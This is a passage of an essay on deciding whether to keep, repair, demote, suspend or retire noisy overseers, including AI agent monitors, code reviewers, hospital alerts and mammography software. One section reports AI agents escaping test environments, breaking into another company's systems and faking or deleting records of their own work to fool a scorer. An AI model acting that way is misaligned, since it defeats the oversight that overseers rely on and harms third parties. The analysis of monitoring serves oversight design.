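The committee could suspend the model without first settling that question. Nurses were overloaded, and hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts for bacterial infections, so even a correct alert might have prompted the wrong treatment. Tuning the model would have required data on a new disease, and retiring it would have meant abandoning it over conditions that might be temporary. Suspending it stopped the harm immediately and let the committee decide later whether to tune or retire it.

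Michigan later turned the alerts back on. It used the first version until it switched to the second in November 2024, although its own researchers had published the poor results in 2021. The hospital may have judged that weak alerts were better than none. But the end of an emergency removes only one reason for the suspension. At the start of a suspension, the operator should decide how accurate the overseer must be before it returns and who will check.

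Tricorder's rule for noisy analysers works better. An analyser above the limit stays off until its author has improved it, so the author has to show that it is good enough to turn back on. Meanwhile, developers get none of its false alarms, so they are not under pressure to accept a hasty fix.

### Clickbusters

Many hospital alerts, such as a reminder that a patient is due for a vaccine, follow simple rules. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites earlier research that found clinicians ignoring as many as 96% of alerts. In one large health system, 53,106 interruptive alerts a month took up about 71 hours of staff time, or roughly five seconds each, which is hardly enough to consider an alert properly.

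The 419 alerts at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville appeared about 488,000 times a week, and staff accepted them 1.5% of the time. In 2020 the centre recruited 24 volunteers, many of them clinicians, for a programme called Clickbusters. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) describes the programme's ten steps. A volunteer examined an alert's rules, how often staff accepted it, the comments they left when overriding it, and the medical evidence. Before suggesting improvements, the volunteer had to ask whether the alert should exist.

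Volunteers in VUMC's Clickbusters programme reviewed 84 electronic health record alerts in two rounds of about three months. They left 32 unchanged, modified 42 and turned off 10. The programme's sponsors or the relevant clinical committees decided on the recommended changes (VUMC News, *VUMC Clickbusters program helps reduce EHR alerts*, 2022).

Some modifications went well beyond rewording. One volunteer replaced a pop-up about high blood pressure in children with a non-interrupting marker next to the blood pressure reading. Another narrowed the scope of an alert about bronchiolitis, a lung infection in young children, and made it easier to act on.

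Clickbusters cut weekly alerts by about 71,000, or roughly 15%. Turning off a single alert about managing chronic illness accounted for 40,813 of these, and the other 51 changes together removed about 30,000. The programme is therefore good evidence for sorting alerts individually, but its largest gain came from removing an alert rather than repairing one.

Fewer alerts don't necessarily mean better care, and McCoy and colleagues did not measure patients' outcomes. The programme also gave points for building changes and a prize for removing the most clicks, so volunteers had a reason to cut useful alerts too. This is less worrying because they left 32 alerts alone and others had to approve the changes.

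An operator can sort an AI overseer's findings in the same way. Suppose developers act on 60% of an AI code reviewer's comments about security, 30% of those about missing tests and 5% of those about naming. The operator might keep the security comments, investigate the ones about tests and drop the ones about naming. With only the overall rate, the operator might conclude that the whole reviewer needs work.

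### Mammography software

The first generation of breast cancer screening software failed, but newer software now does the same task better. The early programs, called computer-aided detection, marked suspicious areas on a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and a radiologist decided whether to investigate. American regulators approved the first in 1998. In 2001 radiologists used such software for less than 5% of screening mammograms. The public insurer Medicare raised its payments for it in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of Medicare patients' screenings.

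In early laboratory studies, the software marked a high share of the cancers on selected mammograms. But after seven American screening centres adopted it between 1998 and 2002, the share of healthy women with a suspicious result rose from 9.8% to 12.8%. Biopsies became about 20% more common, while the cancer detection rate hardly changed.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) examined 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, and false alarms were about equally common. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference. These results weaken a possible defense of the software, that the technology was new and radiologists were still learning to use it.

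The software produced far too many marks. Lehman and colleagues calculated that, even on the most optimistic estimate, it would reveal one additional cancer per 1,000 women, among 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. A radiologist who has dismissed thousands of false marks may well dismiss the correct one too. Radiologists may also look less carefully at areas without a mark. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without the software, recall was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it, though this was a subgroup analysis and could be misleading.

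The software cost more than $400 million a year. *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD* (Fenton, 2015), a commentary on the study, called on Congress to end Medicare's payments for the software.

The old software might have been more useful in place of a second radiologist. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, a randomised trial, concluded that one radiologist with the software could be an alternative to two without it. The American test instead measured whether the software improved the work of radiologists who mostly read alone.

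Newer AI has done well in such a role. In the Swedish MASAI trial of almost 106,000 women, AI decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and marked suspicious areas. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. The false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. AI also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

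The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that a screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. This difference could easily be chance, but the trial was designed to show only that AI was not much worse, meaning a rate less than 20% higher. The results ruled out an increase of more than 18%.

The trial changed both the software and its role, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the improvement. Either way, the success of newer AI doesn't justify the years of paying for the old software, because a clinic that dropped it in 2015 could still have adopted the new system later.

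### Which repairs worked

The cases differ in what the operator changed and how much that achieved.

| Detector | Main change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FindBugs | Where engineers saw the warnings | Failed three times |
| Tricorder, which replaced it | Choice of checks, with continuous feedback | Engineers use it daily |
| Google's text-formatting check | Wording of the message | Complaints stopped |
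| Epic sepsis model | Model, training data and definition of sepsis | Better discrimination, but most alerts still false |
| Vanderbilt's alerts | Scope, placement and removal, alert by alert | About 15% fewer alerts |
| Mammography software | New model in a new role | More cancers found with less work |

The repairs that took little effort worked when someone could name a particular fault, such as a misleading message or a checker running on the wrong files. Google's developers made this easier by attaching complaints to individual findings, which the team could check in minutes. It also helped that Google and Vanderbilt could change or switch off one check without touching the others.

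At both organisations, the person who built a check or alert did not have the final say on whether it stayed. Sadowski and colleagues found that the people who wrote checks were highly motivated to fix problems, because they took pride in their work and because their checks could be removed.

None of these simple repairs made a detector better at telling real cases from harmless ones. The sepsis model and the mammography software were poor at this, and both needed a new model. The success of a reworded error message therefore gives an operator little reason to expect that a similar repair would fix an overseer with the same weakness.

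These features are still weak predictors. The cases are not a random sample, and common features are easy to find once the outcomes are known. Google and Vanderbilt described their own programmes, and organisations seldom publish accounts of failed repairs. Amsterdam's Smart Check also had a fault its operator could name, outcomes staff could check, and a decision-maker who hadn't built it, but its repair failed as soon as the city tried it on new applicants.

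Most of the easy repairs also involved fixed rules. When Google corrected one check, the rest worked as before. A new sentence in an AI overseer's prompt can affect every kind of finding, including those that were already good, so its operator has to retest them all.

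## What is lost when an overseer is switched off

When a repair fails or costs too much, the operator still needs to know what would happen without the overseer. That depends on what would replace it, which could be another tool, human review or nothing.

### The right comparison

Suppose the company with 10,000 agent sessions a week would learn of 4 of its 10 weekly violations without its monitor, because a user complains or another control stops the agent. The monitor catches 9 violations, including those 4, so if the company switched it off, it would miss 5 more a week rather than 9. The table compares the monitor with three alternatives, including a simple program that checks each use of a password against the permissions list.

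| Arrangement | Findings or sessions to read each week | Staff hours | Violations caught that the company would otherwise miss | Hours for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the monitor | 109 | 36 | 5 | 7 |
| Use only the password check | 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Have staff read random sessions | 109 | 36 | 0.07 | 560 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

The monitor finds 5 more violations than doing nothing, at about 7 hours each. It finds 3 more than the password check for 34 extra hours, or about 11 hours each. An operator willing to spend up to 10 hours per violation should therefore replace the monitor with the password check, but should keep the monitor if the only alternative is doing nothing.

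Human review can do better than random reading if staff know where to look. But Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that putting a person in charge of an AI agent isn't enough. They conclude from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents that people must also understand the system, see what it is doing, have real control over it and be able to step in promptly. Otherwise, they tend to be blamed for failures they couldn't have prevented. An operator who retires a monitor and makes engineers responsible for watching their own agents hasn't really replaced it unless the engineers also get the time and logs they need and the authority to stop an agent.

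### Four kinds of loss

The most obvious loss is that some problems go uncaught. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its current monitoring system, which was not running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is the company's own judgement, made with hindsight, and it assumes that the security team would have acted on the alert.

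An overseer's accuracy doesn't show how many problems only that overseer would catch. Anthropic has its Claude models assess the safety of each conversation straight after they respond. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) reports that this flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, with a 1% false positive rate. Since June, self-assessment has also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. The 78% measures agreement with the stronger classifier and leaves out anything that classifier missed, so it understates what Anthropic would lose by switching self-assessment off.

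An operator may also lose deterrence. People who know that something checks their work may take more care, at least until they hear that the checking has stopped. AI agents can also change their behaviour when they expect a check, but not always for the better. According to Henry, the evaluation organisation METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had researched how to fake, edit or delete the records of their own work. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read those records. About 7% of the records METR assessed contained successful fakes, all on a small scale. So an operator shouldn't assume that a monitor deters agents before testing how they behave when they expect one.

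Investigators may lose records they need later. METR and Redwood Research relied mainly on about 1,300 of the agents' records and the agents' message board, and METR could not question the main model involved. An operator can avoid this loss by keeping records without running an overseer, but someone has to make sure that switching off a monitor doesn't also switch off the logging that supplied it.

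Finally, the operator loses data for building a successor. By checking 109 findings a week, staff label 9 violations and 100 innocent sessions that resemble violations. After 11 weeks they have about 100 confirmed violations. Finding that many would take nearly 18 years if they read 109 random sessions a week instead. Such data can be valuable, and Zhang and colleagues say that self-assessment has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. But the labels include nothing that the old monitor missed, so a successor trained only on them may miss the same kinds of violations.

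### Korean Air flight 801

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, once restricted a noisy warning system and put nothing in its place. The system was ordinary software that alerted air traffic controllers when an aircraft descended, or was about to descend, below a safe altitude. The FAA installed it on Guam in 1990 to cover 55 nautical miles around the radar. To reduce nuisance alarms, the FAA then modified the software to block every alert within 54 nautical miles, which left coverage only in a ring one nautical mile wide.

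FAA representatives later described the restriction as a temporary solution, but it took effect in February 1995 and was still in force two and a half years later. An FAA evaluation in July 1995 listed it as an item for information, which required no follow-up. Another evaluation in April 1997 did not mention it. Suspended hospital alerts may also stay off longer than intended if nobody sets a date to review them.

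On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 was approaching Guam at night in rain when it hit high ground about three nautical miles from the airport. The crash killed 228 of the 254 people on board. Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board simulated the warning system with its original settings and found that it would have raised an alert 64 seconds before impact. They concluded that the alert would probably have caught the controller's attention. The controller would then have had to call the airport tower so that it could warn the crew, but the investigators judged that 64 seconds was enough for this and for the pilots to react.

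The FAA's *Boeing 747-300*, a page about the accident, gives the NTSB's probable cause: the captain failed to brief and fly the approach properly, and the other two crew members failed to monitor him effectively. The NTSB listed the restriction only as a contributing factor, along with the captain's fatigue and the airline's inadequate training.

The investigators also did not show that an alert would certainly have saved the aircraft. The controller should have kept monitoring the flight but didn't. He did not notice a different warning that appeared on the radar display in front of him about six seconds before the crash and stayed there for at least 23 seconds afterwards. That warning was only visual, whereas the blocked system would also have sounded an alarm.

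The FAA restored full coverage 17 days after the crash, once it had adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts. Controllers then received about 18 nuisance alarms a day. At that rate, they would have received about 16,000 during the restriction. Handling these at half a minute each would have taken 135 hours, which is little time for a good chance of saving 228 lives. But a controller who had dismissed 16,000 false alarms might have dismissed the real one too. The quick repair also suggests that the FAA could have made the false alarms tolerable without disabling most of the system.

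People know about the restriction at Guam because of the crash, so this case can't show how often operators silence a noisy warning system and nothing goes wrong.

### The argument from catastrophe

Guam is an example of a more general argument for keeping an overseer even if most of its findings are wrong. The argument depends on five premises:

1. Some of the problems that the overseer looks for could do enormous harm.
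2. The overseer catches some of these that nothing else would catch in time.
3. People act on its findings quickly and carefully enough to prevent the harm.
4. The harm they prevent outweighs the time and damage that false alarms cost.
5. No available replacement would prevent as much harm for less.

The agent monitor is a good test case because only 8% of its findings are correct. Staff spend 4 hours checking findings for each real violation it finds, or about 7 hours for each one the company would otherwise miss. Suppose that 1 violation in 1,000 would lead to a disaster costing $10 million, and that an hour of staff time costs $100. The monitor catches 260 violations a year that the company would otherwise miss, which prevents an average of 0.26 disasters, worth $2.6 million. Checking all its findings costs about $189,000, so the monitor is worth nearly 14 times its cost, even though staff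 spend about 7,300 hours, or between three and four years of one person's work, for each disaster they prevent.

With these figures, the argument holds if no better replacement is available. But the result depends heavily on the chance of disaster. At 1 in 10,000, the yearly benefit falls to $260,000, and at about 1 in 14,000, the monitor only breaks even. A company with 520 violations a year can't tell from experience which of these rates is closest to the truth.

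The calculation also assumes that the monitor is as good at catching potentially disastrous violations as ordinary ones. It may be worse, because a disastrous violation could be of a kind nobody has seen before, or the agent could have hidden it. An operator who relies on this argument should therefore test the monitor on planted cases that resemble the disaster they fear.

### Reviewers who stop reading

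Critics of noisy overseers reply that people develop alarm fatigue, meaning they respond less to alarms after receiving many that were false or irrelevant. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed how 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York responded to more than 1.2 million reminders about matters such as vaccinations. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept any given one. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient.

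The study also found that the number of patient visits a clinician handled made no difference, and that clinicians did not respond less to newly introduced reminders as the months went by. It compared clinicians who received different numbers of reminders, so other differences between them may explain part of the effect. Clinicians are also sometimes right to reject a reminder. Still, if these results apply to AI overseers, removing repeated findings may help more than reducing reviewers' other work.

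The review *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites a study in which 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. Another review, *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, covers 48 studies of alerts, 30 of which found negative effects. In some cases, staff deliberately disabled or avoided the alarms.

However, a lack of alert fatigue isn't always a good sign. One person interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that the alerts in their system weren't effective, so staff didn't rely on them and felt no fatigue.

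Alarm fatigue weakens the argument from catastrophe but doesn't always defeat it. If 1 violation in 1,000 leads to disaster, the agent monitor is worth running even when reviewers overlook nine in ten of the real violations it reports. If 1 in 10,000 does, the monitor is no longer worth running once they overlook more than about a quarter. These figures leave out the possibility that the same tired reviewers may also neglect other overseers' findings. Trębacz and colleagues accepted slightly lower recall in OpenAI's code reviewer to keep developers' trust, because people bypass tools that are slow or noisy.

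### Harm from false accusations

The agent monitor raises 5,200 false alarms a year, and so far the calculation includes only the staff time spent checking them. If each one also does more than about $460 of harm, the monitor costs more than it is worth, even with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster.

A false alarm is unlikely to do much harm if it only makes an agent try another route, but it can easily do so if it puts a student through a misconduct hearing or costs a family a benefit payment. Operators may underestimate this harm because it falls on other people.

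Requiring a person to confirm each finding before anyone acts on it would prevent much of this harm. The objection is therefore strongest against overseers whose findings lead directly to penalties. But confirmation offers little protection if reviewers are too tired of false alarms to read carefully or approve whatever the overseer reports.

### False assurance

An overseer can also do harm when it reports nothing. Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's output despite contradictory evidence, or to stop looking for other evidence. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance on OpenAI's code reviewer a serious risk, because teams could start "treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety". They also report that fewer merged changes have needed bug fixes later, which suggests the reviewer has done more good than harm so far.

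Passi and Singh warn that highly reliable AI agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent. The same may be true of reliable overseers. The older mammography software may have made radiologists complacent, since those who worked both with and without it caught fewer cancers when they used it.

A clean report from the agent monitor lowers the chance that a session contains a violation from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000. But engineers may respond by taking more risks, such as giving their agents access to more systems. Without the monitor, 6 of the 10 violations each week go unnoticed. A monitor that catches 90% of violations would leave more than 6 unnoticed only if the total rose above 60 a week. For a monitor that catches half, the total would only have to rise above 12. False assurance is therefore a much stronger reason to retire an overseer that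 misses many problems than one that raises many false alarms.

One way to limit false assurance is to use an imperfect overseer only as a supplement to others. Anthropic already does this with monitors that examine a model's internal activity instead of its words. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says these monitors are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, but are becoming more urgent because models may do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

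An operator therefore shouldn't retire a monitor that reads written reasoning just because this newer type exists, or reject the newer type because it can't do the whole job. Even two rather inaccurate monitors can be worth running together if they miss different problems. Operators may not know whether their monitors do, since the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

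### What outlasts the overseer

Switching off an overseer doesn't undo the changes it has caused. In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) uses the title phrase for the lasting effects of an AI system that an organisation has stopped using. These effects include altered workflows, contaminated records, lost human skill, unrepaired harm to people, damaged trust and unclear responsibility.

The main example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013 to 2019, the tax authority used an algorithm that treated dual nationality as a risk factor to select benefit applications that might be fraudulent. Frimpong cites a parliamentary inquiry that found the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, often demanding repayments of tens of thousands of euros. Many families fell into debt, and in more than 1,600 cases youth-protection services removed children from their homes. The cabinet resigned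 in January 2021. Government reports that year showed fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

These figures cover the authority's conduct as a whole, including officials' decisions to demand the money, so we can't tell from them how much harm the algorithm added. But they do show that switching off a system leaves its victims in debt until somebody reviews their cases.

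Frimpong's other example is much weaker. Between 2014 and 2017, Amazon developed a tool that rated job applicants from one to five stars, based on ten years of its hiring decisions. Most of the people it had hired were men, and the tool learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's". Amazon abandoned the project because it couldn't reliably correct the bias. Recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations, so it could have influenced how they judged applicants later. But Frimpong admits that no independently verified account shows whether it did, and treats this as a sign of how little organisations disclose after they withdraw a system. That may be right, but outsiders would also find no evidence if the tool had left no lasting effects.

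An operator can check for each kind of effect. The questions in the table adapt Frimpong's tests to AI overseers.

| Lasting effect | Question to ask | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Altered workflows | Does any step still assume that the overseer has checked the work? | Restore the earlier check or add a new one |
| Contaminated records | Do files or datasets still contain findings that nobody confirmed? | Mark or remove them before anyone uses them to judge people or train a successor |
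| Lost skill | Can staff do the task well without the overseer? | Have them practise on planted cases before the switch-off |
| Unresolved accusations | Is anyone still suffering because of a finding? | Reopen the decision and correct it |

Lost skill also affects the comparison between an overseer and human review. Frimpong cites research from as early as 1983 showing that people who no longer do a routine task can be poorly prepared to take over when automation fails. The operator should therefore measure how well its staff can review work today, because they may have been better at it before they had the overseer.

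Contaminated records are a particular problem when the old overseer was noisy. If the company had recorded every finding as a violation without checking it, a new monitor trained on those records would learn to repeat the old one's false alarms.

The operator's reason for retiring the overseer determines which past decisions to reopen. If it raised too many false alarms, the operator should begin with people who were penalized solely because of its findings. For example, a university that drops an AI detector because a flag can't prove misconduct should review earlier penalties that were based on a flag. If the overseer missed too many problems, the operator should re-examine the work it passed, starting with whatever could do the most harm. The agent monitor passes about 514,000 sessions a year, including about 52 with violations. Staff could never read all those sessions, but a better monitor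 could if the company had kept the records.

Frimpong proposes a withdrawal procedure that begins by preserving the system's outputs and decision logs. Under this procedure, the organisation also names someone responsible for any remaining harm, and people can still challenge past decisions. The logs may contain private information, so an operator should limit who can read them and set a date for deleting them.

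Frimpong concedes that organisations have good reason to avoid this work, because it produces evidence that others could use against them. They are more likely to do it if customers or regulators require it and protect people who report failures in good faith. For a code reviewer that only gave advice, the work may take only an afternoon of removing old settings. For an overseer that accused people, reviewing past cases could cost more than running the overseer did. But the operator owes those people a correction whether or not it keeps the overseer, so the expense is not a reason to leave it running.

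## A procedure for deciding

Operators who wait for the results before deciding what counts as failure can nearly always find a reason to continue. They should therefore make most of the decision before the next repair begins, in an order that lets them stop early.

1. Fix the task and the required performance. The operator writes down which problems the overseer has to find, what each finding sets in motion, and how much staff time a catch is worth.
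2. Check whether people can verify the findings. Two reviewers separately judge the same few dozen. If they can't settle them, the operator asks the overseer for better evidence, or tests whether the cases it flags contain more confirmable problems than random ones. If neither helps, the operator can go straight to retirement.
3. Diagnose the errors. Staff sort a sample of false alarms and known misses by cause, such as missing information or a rule that experts read differently.
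4. Allow a limited number of repairs, each aimed at a cause from the diagnosis.
5. Measure the result on fresh cases that played no part in the repairs.
6. Compare the overseer with the best replacement, which may be nothing at all.
7. Keep, change, demote, suspend or retire it.

If an ordinary program already does the whole job, the operator can skip to the comparison and save itself the repairs.

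### Evidence for each outcome

| Outcome | Evidence that should lead to it |
|---|---|
| Keep | The overseer meets the requirement on fresh cases, and what it adds to the best replacement is worth the extra cost |
| Change | Its errors have a cause that someone can name and a repair could remove, and the operator has repairs left |
| Demote | It picks out cases worth reading, but its findings are wrong too often to block work or accuse anyone |
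| Suspend | It is doing harm now, or conditions have changed so much that old measurements no longer apply, and the operator can't yet tell whether it will recover |
| Retire | Nobody can verify its findings or show that they beat random selection; or it has used up its repairs and still falls short; or a replacement does as well for less; or the task has disappeared |

Demotion works because an overseer with less authority can be useful at lower precision. Suppose a correct finding saves two hours, checking each finding takes 20 minutes, and 30% of findings are correct. An overseer that only advises breaks even at 17% precision, so this one is worth running. If every finding also blocks a session, and each mistaken block wastes an hour, the break-even precision rises to 44% and the overseer does more harm than good.

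A suspension needs a review date and a condition for return, so that it doesn't drag on like the restriction at Guam.

### Measurements and how many cases they need

To estimate precision, staff draw findings at random and judge each one. Suppose 20 of 100 are correct. The simplest 95% interval for the true share is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

This gives an interval of 12% to 28%. Wilson's method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives 13% to 29%. Both intervals are below 50%, so 33 hours of checking are enough to rule out a required precision of 50%. If 45 of the 100 findings were correct, the interval would be 36% to 55%, which includes 50%. Ruling out 50% would then take about 400 findings with the same share correct.

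The operator should decide beforehand what to do when the interval includes the requirement. An unclear result should count against an overseer that can block work or accuse people, but the operator can reasonably keep one that only gives advice until the evidence is clearly unfavourable. The sample should cover several weeks, because 100 findings about one faulty script are closer to one observation than to 100. Staff should also fix the sample size in advance, since anyone who checks the total after every ten labels and stops when it seems good enough will pass too many overseers.

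Planted cases measure how often a monitor misses. If it misses a share m of them, its chance of catching all of 30 planted cases is (1 − m)³⁰. That chance falls to 5% when m is 9.5%, so a perfect score on 30 cases still allows a miss rate of nearly 10%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases approximates this limit well for all but the smallest samples.

| Planted cases, all caught | Highest miss rate still plausible |
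|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

One miss in 30 raises the limit to about 15%. The operator should also plant harmless lookalikes, such as an agent using a permitted password at an odd hour, because a monitor that flags everything would otherwise score 100%. Even with 300 planted cases, the test doesn't measure how well the monitor catches kinds of violation that nobody thought to plant.

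Neither measurement shows what the overseer adds to the operator's other controls. To find out, the operator can run it in shadow mode and seal its findings for a week while users and other controls report what they notice. Staff then open the findings and count the real violations that nobody else reported. In the running example, four weeks of testing would give about 36 real violations, 20 of them (56%, with an interval from 40% to 70%) found only by the monitor. The monitor therefore catches roughly four to six violations a week that nobody else reports. Those 20 violations would go unattended for a week, so someone outside the test should read the most serious findings at once.

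Shadow mode can't show how people behave when they see the findings. They may read less carefully after a clean report, or stop reading. An operator can measure these effects by switching the findings on and off at random for different teams. Suppose 20 teams use a code reviewer, and each month a random half of them see its findings. The operator compares the two groups on bugs that reach customers and hours spent on review, leaving out the first week after each switch because habits take time to change.

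This design needs many cases and an outcome that people can count without the overseer's help. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the reviewer halves the number of escaped bugs, the operator needs about 70 such bugs in total, and more if they cluster in a few teams. A large software company might collect these in a month or two. An operator whose agents cause one visible incident a month would need almost six years, so shadow mode is the better choice for rare violations.

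### The agent monitor's case

The company with 10,000 agent sessions a week can work through the steps. It wants to know when an agent breaks a rule about access or data. It estimates that 1 violation in 10,000 would lead to a $10 million disaster, so catching one is worth about $1,000, or 10 hours of staff time. It therefore requires the monitor to take no more than 10 hours of staff time for each violation it catches that the best alternative would miss. The monitor must also catch at least 75% of planted violations.

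Staff can verify the findings, because each one quotes a rule and a log entry. The diagnosis shows that 60 of the 100 weekly false alarms concern permitted passwords, which the monitor can't recognise without the permissions list. The company gives the monitor the list and doesn't change the prompt.

For the next four weeks, the company runs the repaired monitor in shadow mode alongside the simple program that checks passwords. The monitor catches 28 of 30 planted violations, so its recall is unlikely to be below 75%. It also raises 196 other findings, 36 of which are correct. Its precision has risen from 8% to about 18%, with an interval from 14% to 24%.

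The monitor found 12 violations that the password check and the other controls missed, and it took 57 more staff hours than the password check, or just under 5 hours for each additional violation. Because 12 is a small count, the true figure could be anywhere from about 3 to 9 hours, but all of that range is under the limit, so the company keeps the monitor. A company that had demanded 50% precision would have had to retire it.

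In a second version of this example, everything else is the same, but the 100 false alarms have dozens of unrelated causes instead of one main cause, so no single repair removes many of them. The company tries three repairs, and each leaves about 100 false alarms a week at the same recall. The monitor still finds 12 additional violations in four weeks, but it now takes 137 more hours than the password check, or about 11 hours per additional violation. The company retires the monitor and relies on the password check.

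This second decision is less certain, because the interval runs from about 7 to 22 hours and the monitor might be within the limit. The company can still decide, because it agreed at the start that doubt would count against the monitor once there were no repairs left to try. Both decisions depend on the estimated risk of disaster. If 1 violation in 1,000 led to disaster, the limit would be 100 hours and the company should keep the monitor in either case.

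### A sample stop rule

The company could have written its rule like this:

> The monitor must catch at least 75% of planted violations and take at most 10 staff hours for each violation that the password check and our other controls would miss. The monitoring team may make three repairs before 31 March, and a repair counts as soon as the team asks for a measurement, whatever the result. The audit team measures each repair on sessions recorded afterwards and on planted cases that the monitoring team has not seen. The head of security, who did not build the monitor and does not manage the people who did, makes the decision. If the monitor falls short after the third repair, or the results leave this in doubt, we switch to the password check within two weeks. A new underlying model, or access to information that the monitor lacked, may justify up to three more repairs, but only if the existing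 prompt first raises at least a quarter fewer false alarms with the new model or information, at the same recall. Another rewording, new examples, a different threshold, new staff, or the money we have already spent does not justify more repairs. The head of security may extend the deadline once, by four weeks, if she publishes her reasons inside the company before she sees any further results. She may suspend the monitor at any time if it is doing serious harm.

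The limit of three repairs comes from the earlier stopping calculation, in which an operator who gives the first round a 20% chance of success should stop after three failures. An operator with more at stake, or a better repair record, could allow more repairs. The rule assigns the decision to someone outside the team because executives in an experiment stayed committed to failing products even when they had written their own rules.

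The test in clause 6 stops every model release from restarting the count, and it takes only a day or two because the labelled cases already exist.

### What official texts require

Official guidance supports several of these steps but leaves nearly all of the numbers to the operator.

The most detailed guidance comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is revising its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Under the *AI RMF Core* (2023), an organisation should determine whether a system achieves its intended purpose and whether its use should proceed. It should give named people the means to deactivate a system that doesn't perform as intended, and have a process for phasing systems out safely. Regular assessments should involve independent assessors or internal experts who weren't the system's front-line developers.

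A companion playbook goes further. NIST's *Manage* lists five situations in which an organisation may need to bypass or deactivate a system:

- The system has reached the end of its lifetime.
- Its risks exceed what the organisation tolerates.
- Adequate repairs are beyond the organisation's capacity.
- The feasible repairs would not meet legal or other standards.
- Monitoring detects an impending risk that nobody can fix in time.

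NIST also recommends setting thresholds for deactivation and criteria for putting a repaired system back into use, and keeping the records for later review. It suggests considering alternatives that don't use AI. However, the five situations mostly concern risk, and a code reviewer that everyone ignores may pose very little. Whether to retire it depends on the more basic question of whether it achieves its purpose.

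The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set binding rules for American federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it detects benefit fraud, or if police use it to detect weapons or violence. An AI code reviewer would seldom be high-impact.

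Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document a set of minimum practices for such systems, and must safely discontinue any that don't comply. The practices include testing before use, ongoing monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies must also assess a system's expected benefit against their existing processes, and have someone who wasn't involved in development review the assessment. For AI that agencies buy, OMB recommends checking whether the supplier has fitted the system to known test data.

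OMB requires agencies to have a plan for suspending a high-impact system that isn't performing "at an appropriate level" until they have fixed it. If they can't reduce the risks properly, they must retire it. But OMB doesn't define an appropriate level, so an agency could complete every required practice for a mediocre detector and keep it.

Agencies' reports after the deadline were mixed. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies in April 2026 for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the required details for 90 high-impact systems in use, and moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued any systems that fell short, but didn't say how many. NASA said it had removed systems that didn't comply, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the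 independent review of its one high-impact system. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, neither replied nor published an update.

Other agencies reclassified systems. The Department of Energy changed two Microsoft Copilot tools at one laboratory from high-impact to not high-impact, which exempted them from the rules. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. These changes may well be correct, since an office assistant is seldom the main basis for a decision about anyone's rights, but an agency that wanted to avoid the rules would make the same changes.

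Which uses count as high-impact is still disputed. Bracken (2026) reports in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* that the Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses in its inventory, and that its inspector general later called for better classification. OMB presumes that AI used as a principal basis for screening job applicants is high-impact. But the government's personnel agency has advised that tools that help evaluate applicants are probably not high-impact, according to Alder (2026) in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*.

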